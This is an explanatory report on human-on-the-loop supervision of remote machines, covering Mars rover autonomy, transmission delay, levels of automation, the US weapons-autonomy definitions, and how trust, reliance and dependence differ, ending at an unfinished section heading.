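# Human-on-the-loop supervision: why remote operators depend on automation, and what distance and delay do to that dependence

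## Supervising a machine from a distance

In human-on-the-loop supervision, a machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Space agencies, armed forces and rescue services all supervise machines this way, and the person is often far from the machine, in another building, on another continent or on another planet. Researchers commonly hold that distance makes the supervisor rely on the machine. The argument for this has several steps, and each is open to question.

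A drive on Mars shows why remote operators depend on automation. On 15 July 2023, NASA's rover Perseverance was crossing a field of boulders when a 35-centimetre rock lay in its way. *Perseverance AutoNav Avoids a Boulder* (2023), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, replays the recorded data. The rover's navigation software, AutoNav, built a height map of the ground from camera images and checked possible paths six metres ahead. It flagged places where a wheel could drop more than 35 centimetres or where the ground could come too close to the rover's underside. The rover then steered round the rock and continued towards the destination its engineers had set.

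Engineers on Earth could not have steered the rover themselves. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits, according to NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*. If the rover had stopped, sent a picture home and waited for instructions, the reply would have taken between 6 and 44 minutes, plus the time someone needed to look at the picture and decide. The planners picked the general route, but they could not always have warned the rover about obstacles in advance. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) reports that the rover drove 759 metres to cross a field that measured 520 metres in a straight line, largely because AutoNav kept steering round rocks too small to show in the orbital images.

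### The control loop and teleoperation

At the rock, the rover ran a control loop, a repeating cycle of four steps: sense, decide, act, and observe the result. Its cameras supplied images, software compared paths, the wheels turned, and new images showed where the rover was and whether the way ahead was clear. Engineers call this returning information feedback. The loop is closed when each action takes account of the last one's result. An open-loop action proceeds without feedback.

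In teleoperation, a person controls a distant machine directly and continuously. The machine senses and acts at the remote site, and the operator decides what it does. Nuclear laboratories have long used this arrangement. From the early 1940s, R. C. Goertz developed pairs of mechanical arms for them. The operator moved a "master" arm, and a "slave" arm on the far side of a protective barrier copied the motion and passed back any resistance it met. Some writers use the word more broadly. Sheridan (1989) counts as teleoperation any extension of human sensing and handling through a communication link, whether a person or a computer is in control. The narrower sense is more useful here because it marks one end of a scale of automation. Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, describes that end as control of the robot's motion without any automated help.

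Fong, Zumbado and colleagues (2013), in *Space Telerobotics*, estimate that real-time teleoperation with force feedback and sharp stereo video requires a link with a delay of no more than 25 milliseconds and a data rate of at least three megabits per second. The round-trip delay between the ground and low Earth orbit is already a few hundred milliseconds.

### How delay led to supervisory control

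Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, mechanical engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how transmission delay affects people controlling a remote arm. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) measured how long people took to complete a simple handling task under delay. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) tested harder tasks and found that most operators, without instruction, made a short movement, stopped, and waited for the delayed picture to catch up before moving again. He called this strategy "move-and-wait".

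Move-and-wait is accurate, and it is slow. Every movement costs one full delay, so the time for a job grows roughly in step with the delay. In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, an article for IEEE Spectrum (1967), Ferrell and Sheridan thought the 2.6 seconds of a lunar round trip might be tolerable. The 188 seconds that they gave as the minimum for Mars would "certainly be excessive". (That figure is the signal's one-way time. An operator waiting for feedback would wait at least twice as long.)

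Engineers cannot make radio signals travel faster, but they can reduce how often the operator has to wait for them. If each command covers more of the task, the job needs fewer commands and involves fewer delays. The remote machine must then carry out each larger command without help, so Ferrell and Sheridan proposed giving it "a degree of autonomy". A computer beside the manipulator would run the moment-to-moment feedback loop, and the person would set goals, watch, make adjustments and occasionally take over. They called this arrangement supervisory control.

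Their design has three loops. The first runs entirely at the remote site, where the computer reads the sensors and moves the arm towards a short-range goal. The second runs through the operator, who sets the next goal after seeing how the last one went. The third runs on the operator's side of the link, where a local computer models the distant machine so that the operator can try out a command and immediately see its predicted result. This prediction is only what they call "quasi-feedback", but it does not have to cross the link.

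With one command in Mantran, a programming language that D. Barber wrote in the same laboratory, the operator could tell the hand to move in a given direction until its touch sensors registered contact or it had gone a set distance. The operator could also specify what the hand should do in either case. Under teleoperation, the operator would have had to nudge the hand forward repeatedly, waiting each time to learn whether it had touched anything. With Mantran, the touch signal had to travel only from the fingertips to the computer next to them.

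In 1967, Ferrell and Sheridan used a small puzzle to show why a person should stay involved, rather than leaving a robot to cope with every contingency by itself. A pair of jaws must move block A to a new position on a grid, and block B is in the way. The jaws can be open or closed and can stand at any of 100 positions, and each block can also stand at any of 100. A computer that treats the whole job as one problem therefore has 2 × 100 × 100 × 100, or two million, combinations to search. If a person splits the job into moving B aside and then moving A, each search involves only the jaws and one block, which leaves 2 × 100 × 100, or 20,000, combinations, a hundredfold reduction. Computers are now so much more powerful that these particular numbers no longer settle the question, but people and machines still divide work this way, with the person breaking up the job and the computer working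 out each part.

Other work of the period followed the same division. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, built a system with three increasingly automatic levels of supervisory control and found that supervisory control had advantages both without delay and with a three-second delay. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, applied supervisory control to undersea vehicles that had to search for and recover objects. Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, described SUPERMAN, a system in which the operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine handled the well-defined ones. Fong and colleagues give the example of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004. Each day the team sent a sequence of commands and received the data recorded since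 the previous sequence.

Perseverance's drive past the rock does not fit the SUPERMAN division as neatly, because the rock was the unpredictable part and the machine dealt with it.

### Automation and autonomy

That difference is roughly the one between automation and autonomy. An automated machine carries out steps or rules that someone set beforehand, while an autonomous machine chooses its own steps towards a goal based on what it senses. A rover that executes "forward ten metres, turn left, forward five" follows the same steps whether or not a rock lies in the way. A rover that receives a destination and works out a path is acting autonomously, even if it leaves identical tracks.

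H. A. Ernst built an early computer-controlled hand that groped for blocks and stacked them. As Ferrell and Sheridan report his view, the second sort of machine must have a picture of the world and of its own place in it, so that it can predict the results of its actions, generate alternatives and choose among them. AutoNav meets that description within its narrow job because it has the height map, the candidate paths and a test for hazards. Such machines are needed where nobody can write the script in advance. *Study and Development of Techniques for Automatic Control of Remote Manipulators* (1976) accordingly set the goal of doing simple tasks in a "partially unknown environment" without human assistance.

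The line between automation and autonomy is blurred in practice, and the terms are used inconsistently. Fong and colleagues write of "autonomous execution" when a robot runs a carefully scripted sequence out of contact with Earth, which is automation by the definition above. Autonomy also describes particular functions better than whole machines. Perseverance, for example, planned its own route around the rock to a destination that people had chosen.

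### Separation in space and in time

Goodrich and Schultz's survey *Human–Robot Interaction* (2008) divides interaction with robots into proximate and remote. In remote interaction, space, and sometimes time, separates the person from the robot. These separations often occur together, as they do on Mars, but they affect a supervisor differently.

Spatial separation means that the supervisor is away from the machine and perceives its surroundings only through a link. The distance can be short, because the link is what matters. Someone who uses a camera to operate a manipulator in the next room is only a few metres away and has hardly any delay. They can respond at once, but only to what the camera shows.

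Temporal separation is the delay between an event and the supervisor learning of it, and between the supervisor's response and its effect. The speed of light sets the minimum delay. A signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, according to NASA. It takes a full day to reach the space probe Voyager 1, which EarthSky's *Voyager 1 reaches 1 light-day from Earth!* (2026) reported had reached that distance on 18 November 2026. An engineer who sends Voyager 1 a command now waits two days to learn whether it worked.

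Delay has other causes besides distance. Orbits and solar activity sometimes cut off contact completely. Low bandwidth also slows communication. Fong and colleagues put the slowest conventional space links at a few hundred bits per second, and at 500 bits per second a one-megabyte image takes over four hours to arrive. The supervisor can also cause delay. Ferrell and Sheridan listed divided attention among the conditions that spoil direct control, and an operator partly occupied with other tasks could learn of trouble late even when standing beside the machine.

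### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for saying that remote supervisors must rely on their machines comes to five steps.

1. A remote supervisor has less information about the machine's situation than the machine has.
2. That information reaches the supervisor late, and the supervisor's response reaches the machine later still.
3. Some decisions cannot wait that long.
4. So the machine must make those decisions.
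5. So the greater the separation, the more the supervisor relies on the machine.

The rover's cameras detected a rock that the orbital images had not shown. Any picture it sent would have been minutes old on arrival, and an instruction based on that picture would have taken minutes more to return. To keep driving, the rover needed to turn before then, so AutoNav made the turn. More generally, a longer delay leaves fewer decisions that the supervisor can make in time, and a poorer link makes the supervisor less able to make those that remain, so the machine makes a larger share of them.

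Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) write in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* that a remote operator has limited information and context, "necessitating reliance on the autonomous system", and that this reliance increases with spatial or temporal separation. They make both claims in their introduction, citing earlier work, as background to an experiment on predicting trust from bodily signals. The idea is much older. Ferrell and Sheridan ended their 1967 article with a sketch of how long a complex task takes under different mixtures of human and machine decisions. They argued that direct control is quickest when the delay is short, and that as the delay grows, the quickest mixture is one with "progressively more reliance" on the machine. They were advising engineers on how to divide the work, and made no prediction about how an operator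 would feel or choose.

The word "rely" can describe an attitude, a choice or a necessity, so different claims can look the same. An engineer may rely on the navigation software in the sense that she has confidence in it, or in the sense that she lets it handle a stretch of ground she could have planned by hand. Once the drive has begun, she relies on it by necessity, because the software will deal with the next rock whatever she thinks of it. Rindfuss and colleagues begin with necessity, in the phrase about limited information, but a paragraph later they describe reliance as "guided by" the operator's trust. Trust can guide reliance only when the operator has an alternative. Where the delay has removed that alternative, an engineer who lost confidence in the software after yesterday's drive would still have to leave the rocks to it throughout today's.

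## In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

Machines differ greatly in what a supervisor can command or forbid, and how quickly. Writers on automation describe these differences by the person's position relative to the control loop.

- In the loop: the machine takes a given step only after a person commands or approves it.
- On the loop: the machine acts without approval while a person supervises and can intervene.
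- Out of the loop: no person can intervene in time to change what the machine does.

With a person in the loop, the machine waits if the person does nothing. With a person on the loop, it goes ahead unless the person intervenes. With the person out of the loop, it goes ahead whatever the person does.

The positions also differ in what happens when the radio link breaks, which has much the same effect as a person doing nothing. A machine that needs approval stops at the next step that requires it, while one that needs no approval carries on unless its designers programmed it to halt when it loses contact. If it carries on, its supervisor is out of the loop until the link returns. The US Department of Defense's first directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in November 2012, required designers of "semi-autonomous" weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that a weapon that lost communications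 would not select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already chosen.

### Authority and place

The definitions above distinguish the two roles by the person's authority, regardless of where the person is. A person in the loop approves an action before the machine takes it, and a person on the loop can veto the action while the machine is carrying it out.

Rindfuss and colleagues distinguish in-the-loop from on-the-loop operators partly by location. An in-the-loop operator is "co-located" with the machine and works with it on every decision. An on-the-loop operator can step in at critical moments, leaves routine ones to the machine, and "may be" somewhere else. These definitions exclude a remote operator who works with the machine on every decision, though they allow an on-the-loop operator to be nearby.

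Such people exist. A bomb-disposal technician who steers a robot by joystick from behind a wall is remote from the robot, and the robot does nothing until she moves the stick. She is not beside the machine, so she does not fit Rindfuss and colleagues' description of a person in the loop. She never hands over control, so she does not fit their description of a person on the loop either. The driver of a self-driving car is in the opposite situation. He sits inside the machine and sees the road through the windscreen, but the car steers without asking him and he can only take over. Authority and place vary independently, and all four combinations are possible:

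| | Person with the machine | Person at a distance |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop (the machine waits for approval) | A driver whose car proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it | A technician steering a bomb-disposal robot by joystick |
| On the loop (the machine acts, the person can stop it) | A driver watching a self-driving car | A controller watching a delivery robot by video, with a stop button |

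The first two premises of the argument that remote supervisors must rely on their machines are limited information and delay. Both come from distance, not from whether the supervisor approves each action or can only veto it. The technician makes every decision but has the narrow view of a remote person, while the driver may notice a hazard before the car does. A study of drivers can therefore show how people behave when they hold only a veto, but not what distance adds. If "on the loop" is defined to include being remote, the claim that people on the loop have limited information is close to true by definition. An experiment that compared a co-located partner with a remote supervisor would change both location and role, so its result could be due to either.

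Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, use the words differently again. Writing about command systems for very fast weapons, they put a user in the loop if the user has complete control to start or stop the automation, and on the loop if the user controls only its planning. Someone who watches a running machine, ready to stop it, is therefore in the loop by their definition, though on the loop by the more common one. An engineer who plans a rover's route and then cannot intervene would be on the loop for Cowen and Williams, but out of the loop if the test is whether she can still change what the rover does.

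### Levels of automation

The distinction between approval and veto goes back at least to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea vehicles, which set out ten levels of automation. At the first level, the person does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out. At the second, the computer works out the options. At the third, it also recommends one, and at the fourth, it picks an action that the person may or may not take. At the fifth, it picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the sixth, it picks an action and tells the person "in plenty of time to stop it".

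From level seven upwards, the computer does the whole job. At level seven it always reports to the person afterwards, at level eight it reports only if asked, and at level nine it reports only if it decides the person should be told. At level ten it also decides whether to do the job at all. For any single action, a person is in the loop up to level five, on the loop at level six and out of the loop from level seven.

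The step from level five to level six changes only the default, and it can look trivial on a screen because the computer shows the person the same proposal. But at level six, the usefulness of the veto depends on how much time the person has to use it. The revised scale that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000 dropped the phrase "plenty of time" from the definition of level six and gave the person a "restricted time to veto" before the computer went ahead.

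Researchers also call the level-five arrangement management by consent and the level-six arrangement management by exception. Suppose a machine proposes 60 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one. Under management by consent, the person must spend 20 minutes of every hour checking, and the machine is idle while they do. Under management by exception, the machine keeps working, and the person can check all, some or none of the actions.

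In Rindfuss and colleagues' experiment, a simulated system examined satellite data for signs of troop movements and produced two new classifications every 30 seconds. Participants were free to open a classification, look at the data behind it, and agree or disagree, but they did not have to. Their second task was to choose places on a map for the satellites to photograph. The experimenters wanted the two tasks to compete for attention, as they did, because the way participants divided their time might reveal how much they trusted the system.

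Cowen and Williams prefer consent wherever there is time for it. They worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result and disregard information that contradicts it, and they argue that having to approve each action keeps the operator engaged. They would also make the operator criticise the machine's proposal and work through alternatives. They make an exception for situations with almost no time to respond, which is a large exception in their subject, hypersonic weapons. Their article proposes experiments but reports none, so their claim that this design would greatly reduce automation bias is a prediction.

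Levels of automation are often criticized as too coarse, because one number for a whole machine hides the differences between its functions. A missile that flies itself to a target picked by a pilot is highly automated in flight but hardly automated in choosing what to hit. The ten-level scale also measures different things at different levels, since the lower levels concern who decides and the upper ones mostly concern whether the computer tells the human what it did. In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended abandoning levels of autonomy as a guide to design. It objected that they focused attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together.

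Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already partly answered these complaints. They divided a machine's work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each its own level of automation. The missile then gets a low level for choosing and a high one for carrying out. This deals with the complaint about a single number, but it does less to answer the Defense Science Board's complaint, because four numbers still describe a division of labour and leave out how well the human and the machine share information. A coarse scale is still good enough to show who has the last word on a particular action, since the machine either waits for an answer or does not.

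### The definitions for weapons

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It classified weapons by the three loop positions. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input. The report counted out-of-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, along with on-the-loop weapons whose supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop.

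The Pentagon's first directive appeared in the same month, and a revised version replaced it in January 2023. The glossary of the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains none of the loop terms. It has three categories of its own:

- An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". (To engage a target is to use force against it.)
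- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

These three categories correspond only roughly to the loop positions, with semi-autonomous as in the loop, operator-supervised as on the loop and autonomous as out of the loop. Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones, so a weapon that is autonomous in the Pentagon's sense may or may not have someone who can stop it. Semi-autonomous weapons include "fire and forget" missiles, which may lock on to a target only after launch. The operator chooses the target and fires, but the definition does not require that anyone be able to call the missile back.

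The Department also had to settle how specific an operator's choice must be. It counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank. An operator who orders a weapon to attack six particular tanks has therefore selected its targets. If the order is to attack any tank of a given model, the weapon selects the targets and is autonomous. Outside war too, approving a general policy does not mean approving each act that follows from it.

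None of the three categories depends on distance. The glossary defines a "remotely operated platform" separately, as one actively controlled by an operator who is not on board. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article on the law of armed conflict, finds that the Pentagon, the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and critics of autonomous weapons all use variations of one core definition: an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. They disagree about what the law should allow, but they all classify weapons by who or what has authority over targeting.

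The directive does not prohibit any of its categories. Its general rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon's category determines how much scrutiny it receives inside the Pentagon. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before the forces field it, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from this review if it has no mode meant for autonomous operation. Some operator-supervised weapons are also exempt, such as those that defend an occupied base or a crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one, as long as they target objects and not people.

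The 2023 revision barely changed the basic definition. As Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the Pentagon removed the word "human" before "operator", though the glossary defines an operator as a person. "Human-supervised" weapons became "operator-supervised" weapons.

A further revision may already have changed the categories. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September, 90 days later, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The memorandum defines controllability, which it requires of military AI, as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop can satisfy that definition because it does not mention prior approval, and it sets no limit on how late the correction may come.

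### Hard cases

Some machines work alone and call a person only when they are stuck. The 2023 directive requires something similar of weapons. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended, it must either end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. While the machine waits for an answer, the person is in the loop. Between calls, a person who is watching and able to step in is on the loop. Someone who does other work is out of the loop until the next call, even if their job title is "supervisor".

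The weakness of this arrangement is that people hear only about the problems the machine detects. Cowen and Williams give the example of an unmanned boat with seaweed around its propeller. The automation keeps the boat on schedule by raising engine power, and if nobody can see the propeller, nobody knows anything is wrong until the engine reaches its limit. They call automation that fails this suddenly "brittle". Their remedy is for the boat to show its operator how fast it is compensating and in which direction, well before it needs help. An operator who sees those readings and can act on them is on the loop before the boat sends a call for help.

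Other supervisors have a veto that arrives too late. The Pentagon's definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires a design that lets operators intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. A weapon might meet that definition on a test range and then, in battle, operate over a link that an enemy is jamming. It would still count as operator-supervised, even though its operator would be out of the loop in practice. Human Rights Watch's 2012 approach is more useful here because it looks at how effective the supervision is.

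An operator's role can also change within seconds. If a defensive gun opens fire on the wrong aircraft and its operator stops it after three seconds, the operator was out of the loop for the shots already fired and on the loop for the shots that were prevented. Whether a veto arrives in time depends on the delay and the speed of the event, so nobody can tell from the control panel. When the delay is long, a machine that waits long enough for a veto to reach it is held up as long as one that needs approval.

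The person with the most formal authority may be the least able to use it well. An operator might see only an "approve" button and a message that the system has confirmed a target. This operator is in the loop, because the weapon will wait indefinitely for approval. The operator can refuse, which is useful if they have information that the system lacks, for example that a ceasefire began an hour ago. But they have no way to tell a correct identification from a mistaken one, so the system makes that decision. The operator depends on it as completely as the rover's engineers depend on AutoNav, though for lack of information rather than time.

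The Pentagon's policy covers this problem, though not in its definitions. The directive requires systems to have controls that trained operators can readily understand and to give clear feedback on their status, so that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions". These are design rules, so a weapon with a very poor display would break them but would still be semi-autonomous, because an operator would still be selecting its targets. Better displays do not always solve this problem. Rindfuss and colleagues told their participants that the system had satellite information they could not see, so even a participant who opened every classification and studied all the available data was judging the system with less evidence than it was said to have.

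One person can hold several positions towards one machine at once, because each position describes the person's authority over a function, and sometimes over a single act. When Perseverance met the rock, its engineers were in the loop for the destination but out of the loop for the turn. Calling the whole rover "human on the loop" would hide both facts.

For weapons, much depends on where one function ends and the next begins. Under the 2023 definition, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must decide which targets to attack, but the weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, draw them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. The classification therefore depends on the word "select". Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, objected in an interview with the Future of Life Institute that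 nobody really knows what it means: "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" The 2023 glossary defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", which can differ by a single click from identifying "potential targets", as a semi-autonomous weapon may do by itself.

*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the entire kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The early steps matter because they can limit which targets the operator gets to choose from. Suppose software examines a thousand vehicles and presents three to an operator, who picks one. The operator is in the loop for the attack, but the software excluded the other 997 vehicles without anyone's approval. If the list is wrong, the operator can refuse all three but cannot choose a vehicle the software left out.

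## Trust, reliance and dependence

Trust is an attitude, reliance is a choice, and dependence is the absence of a choice. An operator who can only choose among three vehicles on a list depends on the software that generated the list, but may still distrust it.

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the usual definition of trust in a machine. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. For example, a controller watching a delivery robot by video trusts it if she expects it to cope with busy junctions, where she cannot foresee what will happen and someone could get hurt.

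Reliance is the observable act of leaving a decision to the machine when the supervisor could do otherwise. For example, a supervisor with a clear picture and a working stop button relies on a robot when she lets it judge the gap in the traffic at a junction. The supervisor is dependent when only the machine can make a decision, because she lacks the information or the time. For example, only the robot can brake if a cyclist pulls out while her video is frozen for four seconds.

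The controller might rely on a robot she hardly trusts because another robot needs her attention more. She might also depend on one she does not trust at all. A worse link would increase her dependence and could lower her trust, since she would see less of what the robot does well.

Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, while other researchers had defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable or as the resulting behaviour. They borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, so defining trust as behaviour would mix the effects of trust with those of the other two. In their example, operators trust an automated system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

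Researchers often use "dependence" for what this report calls reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024), for example, treat dependence as a behaviour in *The relationship of trust and dependence*. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017) come closer to separating dependence from reliance in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*. They propose that an operator must face a salient choice and some risk before trust can explain how a machine's errors change the operator's behaviour.

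### Measuring each one

Researchers measure trust by asking people about it. A common questionnaire, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, has 12 statements about trust and distrust that people rate from one to seven. Because it takes time to fill in, experimenters usually give it after a trial. To follow trust during a task, they use a single slider.

Researchers can measure reliance from what people do. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) lists five behaviours that they can count or time: following the machine's recommendations, handing it a task, overriding it, leaving it alone even when it errs, and the time taken to respond to its alerts. Experimenters can also count how often people open the evidence behind a decision. All of these measures are ambiguous; for example, a supervisor who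 stops checking may have come to trust the machine or may just be busy.

Ranes and colleagues tested whether self-reported trust predicts behaviour. Seventeen US Army aviators each did four five-minute trials on a simulator with four simultaneous tasks, any of which they could hand to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither their general inclination to trust technology nor their trust in this system predicted how long they used it. The system's reliability made no significant difference either. The aviators handed over tracking and resource management more often than the other two tasks, and were more likely to accept a prompt to use the automation when their workload was high.

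With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use. The review by Patton and Wickens is stronger evidence because it pools many studies. They found that the correlation across people between trust and use was quite low on average. When experimenters varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as much as use. Lee and See may still be right that people tend to rely on automation they trust, but a trust score is a poor guide to what a particular supervisor will do.

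Measuring dependence requires a different method, because it concerns what the supervisor could have done. An analyst has to check, for each decision, whether the supervisor had enough information to make it and whether her command would have arrived in time.

Suppose the delivery robot's shift involves 200 decisions. The controller could make 50 of them herself, and she leaves 40 of those to the robot, a reliance rate of 80%. A month later, the link is slower and she has seen the robot make a bad mistake. She can now make only 10 of the 200 decisions, and she takes over 8 of them. Her reliance rate has fallen to 20%, but the robot now makes 192 of the 200 decisions, up from 190. Someone who looked only at that total might conclude that she trusted the robot slightly more than before.

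Some experiments have dependence built into them. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) had 80 people search a hidden grid for odd circles alongside an automated searcher, which reported 20%, 50% or 100% of those it found. Each trial lasted 20 seconds, 80% of the time a perfect search would have taken, so no participant could cover the whole grid alone. For the rest, they had to use the searcher's report or guess. Dekarske and colleagues asked participants about trust directly because, they note, trusting behaviour need not come from a trusting attitude.

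### Misuse, disuse and calibration

People can rely on a machine too much or too little. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They used "abuse" for cases where designers or managers automate a job without regard for how it affects the people doing it. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

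False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose one check in every 1,000 involves a fault, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 2% of the other checks. Over 1,000 checks, it will sound once for a fault and about 20 times when there is none. Its users will probably learn to ignore it, even though it is right in about 98% of checks.

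Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a machine matches its reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's abilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short of them "distrust". They add two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's ability changes. A supervisor's trust has poor resolution if it barely drops when a machine goes from excellent to mediocre. Specificity is how much her trust depends on the particular function or moment. She may rightly trust a drone's navigation but doubt its ability to recognise people, or trust its cameras at noon but doubt them at dusk.

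Misuse and disuse are failures of reliance, and both require that the operator have a choice. An engineer whose commands cannot reach a rover in time is not misusing its navigation software by leaving a turn to it. The calibration of her trust in the software still matters earlier, when she decides whether to send the rover across the boulder field.

### Alarms and silence

A person can trust a smoke detector in two ways. Leaving the building when it sounds is compliance, and staying put while it is silent is reliance. Yamani (2025) uses this example in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, and Meyer set out the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Because "reliance" has a broader meaning elsewhere in this discussion, the narrower kind is called "relying on silence" here.

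False alarms and misses have different effects on whether people comply with an aid's warnings and whether they rely on its silence. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), 68 people monitored simulated drones with the help of a collision-avoidance aid. People complied more with an aid prone to misses than with one prone to false alarms, and relied more on the silence of the aid prone to false alarms. This makes sense, because an aid that warns too readily seldom stays silent when there is danger. Trust fell by a similar amount with both. In Yamani's account of the experiment, trust statistically explained the errors' effect on compliance, but not on reliance on silence.

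Two supervisors could give the same trust score and behave in opposite ways. Relying on silence matters more for a remote supervisor whose machine alerts her only when it detects a problem, because for most of the shift silence is the only information she has.

### When reliance is reasonable

None of these measures shows whether a supervisor should leave a decision to the machine. Dekarske and colleagues state the simplest rule, which is to choose the machine when it is better than the person. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000) gives a fuller version based on expected value. It compares how often the person and the machine miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and weights these errors by how serious they are and how likely a failure is.

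A simplified version needs four quantities. Let *m* be the machine's chance of being right and *h* the supervisor's chance if she decides for herself. Let *C* be the cost of a wrong decision and *k* the cost in time and attention of examining the case. Leaving the decision to the machine costs (1 − *m*)*C* on average, and making it herself costs (1 − *h*)*C* + *k*. Leaving it is therefore reasonable when

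*m* > *h* − *k*/*C*.

Suppose a machine is right 84% of the time, a wrong decision costs £100, and examining a case takes £2 of the supervisor's time. With a full view of the scene, she is right 90% of the time. Over 100 decisions, the machine's 16 errors would cost £1,600, while her 10 errors and her time would cost £1,200, so she should decide for herself. Then she moves to a distant control room, where she has a narrow, grainy picture, and her accuracy drops to 65%. Deciding for herself would now cost £3,700, so she should leave the decisions to the machine, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. She should switch once her own accuracy falls below 86%, slightly above the machine's 84%, because her time also costs money.

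Accuracy alone can mislead when some errors are worse than others. Suppose 20 of 100 satellite images show troops, and missing troops in an image does 10 units of harm while a false alarm does 1. The machine misses 10 of the 20 and raises 6 false alarms, so it is right 84% of the time and its errors do 106 units of harm. The supervisor misses only 2 but raises 33 false alarms, so she is right 65% of the time and her errors do 53 units of harm. Unless the effort of examining the images outweighs the 53 units of harm she would prevent, she should make the decisions herself.

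The supervisor's loss of information also weakens the obvious compromise, in which the machine decides and she corrects it, because she needs the same information to recognise its errors. The table is based on the earlier example, in which all errors are equally serious, and on three further assumptions: each decision has two possible answers, she objects whenever her answer differs from the machine's, and her errors are independent of the machine's.

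| Per 100 decisions, machine right in 84 | Supervisor 90% accurate | Supervisor 65% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if she decides everything | £1,200 | £3,700 |
| Cost if the machine decides everything | £1,600 | £1,600 |
| Machine's 16 errors that she objects to | about 14 | about 10 |
| Machine's 84 correct decisions that she objects to | about 8 | about 29 |

When the operator is 90% accurate, nearly two-thirds of her objections to the machine are justified. At 65%, only about a quarter are, so overruling the machine whenever she disagreed would do more harm than good. The advice to rely on the machine is sound, but following it lets through even the 10 errors she spotted.

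A supervisor with a poor view would also be slower to notice the machine getting worse. If the machine's accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, a supervisor with a good view would object to 36 decisions in 100 instead of 23. With the poor view, her objections would rise only from 40 to 45, which she could easily put down to chance. She would need roughly eight times as many decisions to be equally sure that something had changed. If her own judgments were only 50% accurate, she would object to half of all decisions however accurate the machine was.

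If the same blurred image fools both of them, the position is worse than in the table, since they will then agree on the wrong answer. The rule also assumes that the supervisor knows *m* and *h*. A remote supervisor may have to take the machine's reliability from past tests, because she can no longer judge it well from her own post. (Whether real supervisors catch errors also depends on complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works.)

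### Predicting trust in a satellite-monitoring task

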